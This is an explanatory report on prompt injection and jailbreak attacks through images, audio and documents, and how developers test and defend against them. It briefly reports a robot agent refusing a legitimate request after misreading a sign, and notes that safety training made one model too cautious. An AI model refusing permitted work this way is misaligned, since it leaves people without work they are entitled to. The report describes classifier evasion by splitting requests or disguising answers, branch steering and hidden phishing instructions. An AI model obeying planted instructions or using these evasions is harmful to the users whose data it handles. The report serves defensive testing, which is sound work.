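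Robots face a related problem because they should obey some of the signs that strangers write. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two staged cases with a robot arm, a camera and GPT-4o as the planner. In one, a nearby artwork bore an instruction to stop and look around, and the agent raised a false alarm and refused a legitimate request. In the other, the agent ignored a handwritten note warning that the paint on a toy was still wet and moved the toy into a box.

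Training the robot to ignore all writing would stop it from following irrelevant signs, but would also make it miss relevant ones. The robot needs to judge whether a sign is relevant to its task. Two cases with a model from 2024 can't show how often current robots misjudge this.

### Injection rates in system cards

Developers' own tests suggest that agents became much harder to hijack during 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

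If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 86% of the time within ten attempts. The measured rate was still below 86% after 200 attempts, so attacks must have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. A developer needs to know which scenarios are vulnerable, because an average rate can hide a task that an attacker can hijack almost every time.

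*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an independent digest of a later Anthropic card, reports that single attacks on Claude Mythos Preview in computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6. In browser use, attacks on Mythos Preview without safeguards succeeded in 1 of 148 cases.

Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other part of its agent safety tests, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports from the same card that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The headline overstates this evidence, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar ones. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan,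 attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Safeguards outside the model account for part of the progress. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that adapted its attempts, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. A company that uses the same model without those safeguards shouldn't expect the lower rate. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

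These rates show that agents with image input can resist most of the attacks in their developers' tests. But the rates combine instructions the agent read as text with instructions it saw in a picture, so they don't measure how much safer the same agents would be without image input.

### What attackers have used so far

Most of the results above come from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers built the page, planted the attack and often chose the user's task. Flaws in products already in use are stronger evidence of practical risk. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes one in Manus, a commercial agent. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email containing disguised code, and Manus ran the code before warning the user. The flaw, which has since been fixed, involved text rather than an image or recording. DeepKeep's finding is the nearest equivalent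 for images, but its announcement doesn't give enough detail for others to confirm it.

Criminals have started to use planted instructions too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

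Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The phishing emails tried to trick the recipient and also contained hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda lists four common ways of hiding such instructions, all of which use text or code. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

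There appears to be no documented case outside tests of an attacker hijacking an agent with an image or recording. Attackers may have had little reason to try, since text reaches more agents and usually works better. This could change as defences against text attacks improve. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text and invisible characters before content reaches an AI system, but this would not remove words in a picture.

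## How can developers anticipate attacks through a new modality?

Developers can anticipate many attacks by working out who can supply the new kind of input, how it reaches the model, and what the system can do after reading it. They can then take most of their test cases from known attacks on text and computer vision models. Testing measures how often those attacks succeed, but it can't rule out an attack that nobody thought to include.

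Suppose the traveller's assistant still accepts only typed text. It can search the web, read her email to find bookings, and send email. The company that develops it plans to replace the model with one that also accepts images.

### Listing who can supply images

The new model may receive pictures from the emails and web pages the assistant reads, as well as from the new upload button. The company might overlook the emails and web pages if it thinks only of the button.

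| Source of the image | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
| The traveller's upload | The traveller, or whoever made the picture she uploads |
| Her photograph of a public place | Anyone who can put up a sign or a sticker there |
| An email | Any sender, through attachments, logos or signatures |
| A web page | The site's owner, advertisers and people who post reviews |
| Pictures saved from earlier conversations | Everyone above, possibly weeks earlier |

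Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven kinds of attacker by their access, a useful check on this list. One sends prompts, another learns from the replies to many prompts, and a third controls outside content such as PDFs and emails. The other four can influence training data, fine-tuning data, the supply of software and model files, and the company's own systems, respectively. For example, if the new model includes an image encoder from a public repository, whoever maintains that repository belongs on the list.

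One person can fill several of these roles. An attacker might open an account with the assistant, test pictures until one works, and then put that picture on a web page where other people's assistants may load it. The company therefore shouldn't assume that a third party gets only one untested attempt.

### Tracing every conversion

The company should next trace a picture from each source to the model and write down every program that changes or copies it. A scanned ticket attached to an email might pass through the mail software, a PDF reader, a resizing step, a filter and the encoder. The PDF reader may also extract comments, metadata and attached files, any of which could reach the model as text.

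In *多模態注入*, a post on multimodal injection, the security blogger Eric (2026) argues that a file format is not a security boundary. He looks instead at whether hostile content survives the conversions and whether the model's output can trigger another program. For a document, he recommends keeping a fingerprint of the original file, the version of the extraction program, the extracted content and the final request sent to the model. These records let a tester distinguish an attack that the model resisted from one that never reached it.

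Searching the extracted text for instructions can miss attacks that use pictures without words. NVIDIA warns that early-fusion models such as Llama 4 allow these attacks because they represent a picture of a stop sign much as they represent the word "stop". Models with a separately attached encoder can also interpret such a picture, so developers should test wordless pictures whichever design they choose.

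### Listing the reachable actions

A board member of OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes software security guidance, advises security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to control what it can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026). For the assistant, this means developers list what would happen if a hostile picture fooled it, and then estimate how likely that is.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, sort the consequences of planted instructions into three groups: loss of availability, loss of integrity and loss of privacy. All three apply here:

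| What the assistant can do | What a hostile picture might cause |
|---|---|
| Answer | A false closing time, or a long pointless task that delays the reply |
| Search the web | A query that contains private details from her email |
| Display a linked picture in its reply | A request to the attacker's server, with private data in the picture's address |
| Send email | Copies of her bookings sent to the attacker, or the same hostile picture sent to her contacts |

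The traveller's device automatically fetches the picture linked in the reply, so displaying the reply is an exit point. A list of tools could leave it out, because displaying a reply doesn't look like an action.

This table also helps the company divide its testing budget, with more attempts for the email tests than for false answers.

### Carrying over known attacks

The company can build its first set of attacks by asking what each known attack would look like as an image. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, survey attacks on text, images, audio and video for people who build such systems. Their survey and the attacks described earlier suggest these tests for the assistant:

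| Known attack | Version to test |
|---|---|
| A typed forbidden request | The same request in print, in handwriting and in a screenshot |
| A request spread over several messages | Parts in different pictures, or divided between a picture and the typed text |
| Instructions planted in a web page's text | The same instructions in a picture on the page |
| Small pixel changes that fool an image classifier | Small pixel changes optimised for the assistant's reply or action |
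| A patch that fools a classifier | A patch in one corner of a photograph or screenshot |
| Rotation, warping or a change of colour | The same changes applied to the pictures above |
| Poisoned training data with a visual trigger | Ordinary objects or reflections that might act as a trigger |

Some text attacks already resemble image attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that writes a forbidden word in ASCII art. Chatbots that refused a request containing the plain word gave harmful information when the drawing replaced it, although the request meant the same thing. A company whose text model fails this test has reason to expect similar failures with words printed in images.

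Kapoor and colleagues also chart which attacks researchers have tried across modalities. For attacks that use images to affect text, the chart includes studies of optimised inputs, poisoned training data and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular item was in the training data. It includes no studies of model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the training data. The company can't treat this gap as evidence of safety, because it shows only that the survey found no such study by May 2025.

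### What the standards add

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* warned that attackers could hide instructions in images accompanying harmless text, and it listed defences for multimodal models as a subject for further research. According to Eric, the 2026 entry defines prompt injection to include images, audio and video, along with retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says this edition widens the entry to cover cross-modal attacks, and the vendor Respan also presents them as an addition, although the 2025 entry had mentioned them.

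Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by factors such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. These categories apply to any modality, so developers can reuse the ones from their text tests. However, Vassilev and colleagues warn that a defence developed only against changes to one modality is unlikely to be robust, because attackers can change several at once. They also note that training a model on hostile examples may become prohibitively expensive as the number of modality combinations grows.

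MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, is organised by attackers' tactics and techniques, so it is most useful for tracing the steps of an attack, such as from a malicious image to a stolen email. A company that looks only for a heading on images could miss the entry on indirect prompt injection, which covers multimedia as well as text.

OWASP's entry is the easiest starting point for the assistant because it lists the kinds of input to consider. The NIST taxonomy adds attacks on training data and privacy, and ATLAS adds the attacker's steps before and after the injection. But a standard can't determine how many successful attacks the company should tolerate. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation on this because it depends so much on the application.

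### Parity testing

In a parity test, testers put the same request through each channel and compare the refusals. (A channel here is a route by which a request can reach the model, such as typed text or a photograph.) The comparison has to be request by request. Suppose the company sends 200 forbidden requests as typed text and as photographs of the same words:

| | Refused as a photograph | Answered as a photograph |
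|---|---|---|
| **Refused as text** | 170 | 24 |
| **Answered as text** | 4 | 2 |

The assistant refuses 194 requests (97%) as text and 174 (87%) as photographs. Of the 28 requests with different outcomes, it refuses 24 only as text and 4 only as photographs. If neither channel were weaker, the split should be roughly even, and one this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 such tests. The table also gives the developers 24 specific failures to study, which they couldn't identify from the overall rates.

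The test needs controls. The testers should also send the typed request with a blank image, because attaching even a blank image can change how often a model refuses. They should send harmless requests in the same formats, to check whether the assistant refuses every photograph. And they should ask the assistant to read the words in each picture, since a failure to read them can look like a refusal.

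An assistant can refuse forbidden requests equally often in both channels and still be unsafe, for example if it answers 30% of them in each. Attacks that change pixels without adding words have no typed equivalent to compare against, so they need separate tests.

To test how a model handles planted instructions, testers can put the same instruction in a document and in a picture. Eric did this on a small scale with Gemma 4, an open model. He asked it to summarise an event poster under four conditions: with no planted instruction, with the instruction in accompanying text, with it printed clearly on the poster, and with it printed faintly on the poster. He also gave the model a fake secret to keep, so that any leak would be obvious.

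The model correctly reported a code printed on the poster in all 20 runs, five for each version, so it was receiving the pictures. It never obeyed the instruction or revealed the secret. Eric rightly concludes that this doesn't show whether text or images are more dangerous, because the attack failed in both forms. The result for the faint version is even harder to interpret, because the model could have read the code near the top without reading the faint words below it.

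### A thousand cases, or fifty

The company now has to decide how many combinations to test. Suppose it chooses:

- 4 channels: typed text, photographs, screenshots and scanned documents
- 10 types of harm
- 5 transformations: unchanged, split into parts, degraded, buried in other material, and presented as a form
- 5 languages

Testing every combination once takes

$$4 \times 10 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}000$$

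cases. Adding audio as a fifth channel would take this to 1,250, if all five transformations had an equivalent in sound.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer cases. Every pair of values must appear together in at least one case, so each language appears with each channel, each harm with each transformation, and so on. The 10 harms and 5 transformations alone form 50 pairs, and each case can cover only one of these pairs, so the set needs at least 50 cases.

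Fifty is also enough. Number the harms $h$ from 0 to 9 and the transformations $t$ from 0 to 4, and make one case for each combination of the two. Then choose the language and the channel by

$$\text{language} = (h + t) \bmod 5, \qquad \text{channel} = (h + 2t) \bmod 5$$

where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. The second formula gives five values for four channels, so the testers can assign the extra value to any channel. Every pair then appears at least once.

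Pairwise testing needs fewer cases because it doesn't try to cover every combination of three or more values. There are 750 possible sets of three values from different categories, and each case contains four of them, so fifty cases can cover at most 200, or 27%. If the assistant fails only on split requests about weapons in Portuguese, the pairwise set could include each pair of those three values without ever combining all three, and would then miss the failure.

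Testing every combination of three values would take at least 250 cases, because harm, transformation and language alone have 250 combinations. If a failure occurs only with one exact combination of all four values, 50 cases chosen without knowledge of it have a 5% chance of including that combination. The company could use the 50 pairwise cases as a quick check on every new version, then test more combinations around any failure and around the actions that could do the most damage.

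### What no successes can prove

Running each case once gives little information about its success rate, because a model may resist an attack on one attempt and fail on the next. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

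If the company makes 1,200 attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.25%. If it splits those attempts equally among four channels, each channel gets 300, and its bound is about 1%. For all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 1.5%.

To show that a single case has a success rate below 1%, the company needs 299 attempts without a success, or 299,000 attempts for all 1,000 cases. Eric made only five attempts with each version of the poster. All of them failed, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45% for that poster and wording.

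These bounds also assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 1,200 attempts consist of 40 pictures sent 30 times each, and the model always responds to a given picture the same way. The company then has only 40 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.25% to about 7%.

Even 1,200 independent attempts cover only the kind of attacks that the testers sampled. The 0.25% is a bound on the success rate of another attack drawn at random from the same collection, but a real attacker can look for a picture that the testers left out. If he finds one that works every time, the bound is still correct for the testers' collection but doesn't apply to his attack.

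Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, because defences often fail against attacks that their designers didn't foresee. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an undesired behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Testing is still useful, because removing the easy attacks may raise the effort an attack requires beyond what many attackers will put in.

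### Setting a release condition

The company should set its release condition before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the tests show. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring a system's different qualities together, because improving one can damage another. For the assistant, the conditions might be:

| Measure | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Planted pictures that make the assistant send email | No successes in 1,200 attempts |
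| Forbidden requests answered | At most 2% in each channel |
| Difference between typed and image requests | At most 2 percentage points |
| Harmless requests refused | At most 1 percentage point more than in the current version |
| Attacks through text alone | No more successful than against the current version |

The last condition is there because the company is changing the model, and training on images can weaken a model's refusals of typed requests.

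Whether these limits are strict enough depends on how many attacks the company expects and how much harm each could do. If the assistant encounters 2,000 hostile pictures a month, a success rate of 0.25% means five successful attacks. That may be tolerable if each makes the assistant give a wrong closing time, but not if each makes it forward a traveller's email.

Requiring that no attacks succeed can also reject a fairly robust assistant. If attacks have a true success rate of 0.1%, at least one would succeed in 70% of tests with 1,200 attempts. The company might then repair the failure and run the test again, but retesting can let a less robust assistant pass by chance. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If the company ran that test five times with new attacks and counted only the best result, the chance would rise to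 72%. The company could reduce this problem by keeping some attacks hidden from the developers and limiting the number of retests.

If the assistant fails only the email condition, the company could still let travellers upload photographs while continuing to block the model from seeing pictures in emails and web pages. It would need to test that narrower product, since a traveller can still photograph a hostile sign.

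### What developers have tested before release

Vassilev and colleagues report that some developers are moving towards red teaming before release, in which testers act as attackers. Published examples cover parts of the procedure above. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports a separate test with requests that combine images and text. In Anthropic's computer-use tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker had up to 200 attempts, which revealed much more risk than the success rate of a single attempt.

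OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers before it released GPT-4o's speech features in 2024. It also converted existing text tests into speech with a synthetic voice, which is a low-effort way to start a parity test. But a test limited to clean synthetic speech would have missed how much more vulnerable GPT-4o Audio Preview was to speech with an echo.

OpenAI's detector for text in pictures given to GPT-4V addressed an obvious attack, a forbidden request in print, but often missed a simple variation in which key words were split across several pictures. Testers have a better chance of finding such gaps if they combine each known attack with several transformations.

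### Monitoring after release

Vassilev and colleagues recommend logging activity so that a company can identify attacks and respond, for instance by banning a malicious user. Banning works against a jailbreaker, but when a planted picture hijacks the assistant, the account belongs to the victim, and banning her would leave the picture in place for the next traveller. The logs therefore need to record where each picture came from, its converted versions, and any action that followed. Since travellers' pictures may show passports or other people, the company also has to limit who can see these records and how long it keeps them.

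A fake secret like Eric's can also help detect leaks after release. The company could give some test accounts an invented booking containing an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to that address would reveal a leak even if the company hadn't recognised the picture that caused it.

A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Invicti explains that OWASP compared its members' votes with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Members ranked prompt injection first, but the incidents alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes the difference to strong defences. Alternatively, victims may not notice these attacks, or their reports may never reach such a database. Developers can't tell from the totals which explanation is correct.

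The company should add every attack it finds to its test set and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the resizing software or the filter. It should also repeat them when it gives the model a new tool, even if the image input stays the same, because the tool changes what an attacker can do with a malicious image.

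## Which defences hold whatever modality the attack uses?

No single defence works against every attack. The defences that depend least on modality limit what a system can do after it processes a hostile input, but they mainly protect against planted instructions. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is a classifier that checks the model's answer, because a forbidden answer looks much the same whether the user typed the request or photographed it.

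| Defence | New version for each input modality? | Against jailbreaks | Against planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifying the input | Yes | Some optimised inputs | Only those hidden in small changes |
| Classifying the input | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Classifying the answer | No, if the answer is text | Partly | Rarely |
| Safety training | Needs examples in each | Partly | Only if the training covers them |
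| Provenance labels | No | No | Can block actions that use untrusted data |
| Planning before reading | No | No | Stops new actions, but not false information |
| Narrow permissions | No | Limit actions, but not answers | Limit the damage |
| Confirmation by the user | No | No | Partly |
| Switching a modality off | Not applicable | Closes that route | Closes that route |

### Cleaning and checking each input

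Purification alters an input before the model receives it, to try to destroy whatever the attacker added. *SHIELD* (2025) lists several versions for images, including smoothing pixel noise, masking irrelevant parts of the picture and converting the picture to text.

Qi and colleagues tested a method called DiffPure in 2023. It adds random noise to a picture, then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version. If $x_0$ is the uploaded picture and $\eta$ is random noise, the generator starts from

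$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where a larger value of $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ means more noise. The noise should drown out the attacker's small changes while leaving enough of the scene for the generator to restore. The table gives the share of MiniGPT-4's replies with at least one toxic attribute, which was 34.8% with an ordinary picture:

| Largest change to any colour value | No purification | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
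|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32 steps | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64 steps | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

At the middle noise level, purification removed about 86% of the increase caused by the subtlest attack (16.1 of 18.8 percentage points). At the other two levels, it removed less than a third. A developer would therefore have to choose the noise level carefully, and the best level varied with the attack.

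The researchers didn't try an adaptive attack, and they warned that one might defeat the defence. An attacker who knows about the purification step can include it in his optimisation and look for changes that survive it. The researchers also measured toxicity but not how well the model could still read a purified picture. Heavy noise could erase the small print on a ticket, but large letters on a noticeboard, and any instructions they spell out, would probably survive.

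None of this work carries over directly to sound. A developer would need a different generator to clean recordings and have to test again which noise levels remove an attack without destroying the speech.

Text recognition takes fewer resources and lets a service reuse its filter for typed text. The service extracts the words from a picture, or transcribes a recording, and sends the text to that filter. This method misses attacks without words, and it can fail when the filter and the model receive different versions of the input. If the agent also reads the transcript, any planted instruction that the filter misses may become more effective, as happened in the document tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

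Image and audio classifiers avoid the conversion to text, but they often cover only some attacks. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) compared several defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old open model. ECSO reduced the success rate of two image attacks to about 10% but did little against attacks that relied mainly on text. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that judges whether content is safe, performed very well when an attack used one modality and worse when the attack disguised a request across both text and images. The paper ranks its own defence, FlowGuard, best overall, but other researchers would need to confirm that result.

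### False alarms, accidental and deliberate

Hostile inputs are usually rare, so a filter can flag far more harmless inputs than hostile ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures a day, ten of them hostile. A filter that catches 90% of hostile pictures and flags 1% of harmless ones will stop nine attacks and block about 1,000 harmless uploads.

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to harmless pictures so that guard models, the separate models that screen requests, would reject them. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures on public sites. When people download them and use them in ordinary requests, the service blocks those requests.

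The attacker can't know what a person will type alongside the picture, so Shi and colleagues optimised each picture to make the guard model's encoder represent it much like a varied collection of unsafe images. This worked with many different questions, because a strong enough danger signal in the picture can outweigh harmless text. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four guard models.

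These were white-box attacks, so the rates don't apply to a commercial filter whose weights are secret. But they do show that an image filter adds its own image encoder, which an attacker can exploit. Suspending accounts after repeated alarms would make the problem worse, because it would penalize the innocent user. The researchers also note that frustrated customers may turn the filter off.

### Checking the answer instead

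A jailbreak succeeds only if the model gives a forbidden answer, so a developer can put a classifier on the output, where it doesn't have to process the photograph or distorted voice used in the attack. But if the model answers in speech or pictures, the classifier has to handle those formats.

Anthropic's first version of this approach used one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

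*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around that design. Some split a request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the request. Such disguises can make the answers worse. In two attacks of this general kind, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% in one and 32.3% in the other.

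The researchers addressed this by having one classifier read the request and the answer together while the model was still writing. To reduce the computation needed, they later added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier.

People then tried to jailbreak each system on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five of them:

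| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

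Cost clearly fell, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the last system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. There is better evidence of improvement in how widely the jailbreaks worked: four of the 13 found against the first system worked on all eight questions, but nobody found one that did so against the last system. Experts working outside the main programme did find such jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

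The main results aren't divided by modality, so they don't show how well the classifiers handle requests in pictures. The answer is still text, which should help them. But a classifier that compares the answer with the request loses some of its advantage if it receives only the typed part of the request. A probe uses the model's own activity, which the picture affects, so it doesn't need another image encoder. But if a picture shifts that activity in the way described earlier, a probe trained on typed requests could miss the request in the picture. A developer could test this by sending the same requests as text and as pictures and comparing the probe's scores.

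Output classifiers do much less against planted instructions, because an email that sends the traveller's bookings to a stranger contains nothing forbidden.

### Training on shared representations

A developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests after it combines the inputs. Li and colleagues argue that defenders can no longer assume they know which modality an attacker will use, and call for safety training that keeps the modalities consistent. In principle, if a typed request and a photographed one produce similar internal representations, training the model to refuse one should help it refuse the other.

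In the experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier, safety training made a model much harder to attack but also much too cautious. The experiments used a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show how well the model would resist an attacker who studied it and adapted.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, using attacks designed for each defence. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them.

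The attackers used several kinds of search. In general, a program or a person proposes an attack, sees how close it came to succeeding, and uses that feedback to propose a better one. The attackers had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see a filter's confidence score. The success rates are measured after a long search, so they don't mean that 90% of single attempts would succeed.

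Adding instructions to the prompt was among the weaker defences. Two methods that remind the model of its task kept the success rate of standard attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training did no better against adaptive attacks, which raised the success rate from 2% to 96% on one model trained to ignore planted instructions. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model's internal representations to resist jailbreaks, failed every time in one adaptive test. These tests used text, but the results are a reason for caution about safety training that relies on representations shared across modalities.

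Adaptive attacks also got past separate filters, evading three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

People can find attacks that automated search misses. On a selected group of tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 people in an online competition together succeeded every time. A developer who runs only automated tests could therefore overestimate a defence.

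Image attacks may be even harder to defend against than text attacks, because simple gradient methods reliably break defences for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues call these methods unreliable on text. Purification and image filters that have been tested only against standard attacks therefore deserve particular caution.

None of the 12 defences separates planning from untrusted content. Separating the two doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so the failures of filters and training are weak evidence of how well it would work.

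### Labels that survive conversion to text

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from and how much the system trusts it. Suppose the sheet on the museum's noticeboard gives a false email address for bookings. Text recognition turns the address into ordinary text, but the label "from a photograph, untrusted" can stay with it. If the assistant tries to email the traveller's passport number there, a separate program reads the label and blocks the message.

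The program doesn't need to recognise an attack or interpret the picture. It would apply the same rule to an address from a recording, a video or a web page. What matters is that the label survives every conversion, including translation and summarising. A simple rule for combining data is

$$t\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big) = \max_i\, t(x_i)$$

where $t$ is 0 for trusted data and 1 for untrusted data. A summary of nine trusted emails and one hostile photograph is therefore untrusted.

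The model mustn't set the labels itself, or a picture could cause it to label the address trusted. In the designs that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses formally, ordinary software attaches the labels and a monitor checks them before allowing a request. The traveller's own uploads also need an "untrusted" label, because a photograph she took may contain words a stranger wrote.

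Labels cause false alarms. The traveller's hotel, airline and museum all email her from outside addresses, so a rule against sending anything to an untrusted address would block many legitimate replies. The problem is worse if one model reads everything in a single context, because everything it writes after reading the hostile sheet needs the "untrusted" label. A developer can avoid this by never showing the sheet to the part of the system that chooses actions.

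Labels don't stop jailbreaks. A forbidden request really does come from the user, and an accurate label only confirms this.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models. One plans the task from the user's request and never sees untrusted content. The other reads the untrusted content and answers questions about it, but can't call tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan.

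Suppose the traveller asks her assistant to email the museum's closing time to her sister. The planner writes three steps: read the closing time in the photograph, look up the sister's address and send the email. An instruction on the noticeboard to forward her bookings can't add a fourth step, because the planner has already finished. This protection works the same way whether the instruction arrives as print, speech or video.

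The noticeboard can still supply a false closing time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over which actions run from control over the data in those actions. Separating the models protects only the first. CaMeL and a similar design called Fides therefore add rules about data, such as which information an email may contain. A developer could also require the reading model to return only a time, so that a hostile notice can't put its own text into the sister's email.

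Some tasks can't be planned this way. If the traveller says "do whatever the hotel's letter asks", the required steps are in the untrusted letter. The planner can't list them without reading it, and reading it would remove the protection.

The original CaMeL tests used tools with clear functions, such as sending an email, and represented the simulated applications as structured data. Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL's approach on images by building an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. Its planner has to write the whole plan before seeing the screen, including what to do if a window is already open or a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in the original tests.

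This made the agent much less useful. An unprotected agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically graded tasks. The protected version solved 62 of those (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The higher figure applies in practice only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

The paper also reports that a small open model did 19% better with the protection when the protected version was allowed three attempts. On a single attempt, the protected version solved 51 tasks, compared with 60 for the unprotected model.

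The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on Fides, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many. These figures measure computation, and the extra waiting time would depend on how much of the work a service can do in parallel.

The design was also vulnerable to attacks made specifically for it, which the researchers call branch steering. For example, if a plan includes the step "if there is a cookie notice, close it", an attacker can place an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. An agent that clicks on it is still following its plan but ends up on the attacker's site.

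Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's code, and the other asked an independent model to check the result. The first stopped only some fake notices. Optimised changes to an advertisement's pixels got past even the stricter second check. That check also raised many false alarms and increased the token cost to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent. The researchers left out rules about data because a click could log the user in or delete a file, depending on its position.

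Even so, an attacker who can only choose among the branches of a plan has far less freedom than one who can write new instructions. If the plan contains no payment, the attacker can't use a picture to add one directly, although a click on the wrong site might still have unforeseen consequences.

This design doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because the planner trusts the user. A user's request for a forbidden action goes directly to the planner.

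### Permissions and confirmation

The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold permissions it doesn't need. If the traveller's assistant can read her calendar but not her bank account, no picture can make it transfer money. Natanzi and Tang recommend narrow permissions for systems that read outside content, along with provenance labels, human approval and sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

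Sun and colleagues conclude that limits of this kind protect more consistently than changes to the model. They compared 15 defences for multimodal systems on an index of their own. Their theoretical argument borrows a formula for communication channels:

$$C = B\log_2(1 + S/N)$$

Here $C$ is the channel's capacity, $S$ the useful signal, $N$ the noise and $B$ the bandwidth, which in this analogy stands for the range of actions and information flows that the system allows. Defences inside the model improve $S/N$, which is inside the logarithm, so each improvement adds less than the last. Restricting $B$ limits the damage directly. Nobody has shown that real models follow the formula, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on it, because software can block whatever the model lacks permission to do, regardless of what the model has read.

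Narrow permissions make an assistant less convenient to use. An assistant that can't send email can't be hijacked into sending it, but the user has to copy each draft into an email and send it herself. A developer can reduce this inconvenience by granting a permission for one task or one recipient and then withdrawing it.

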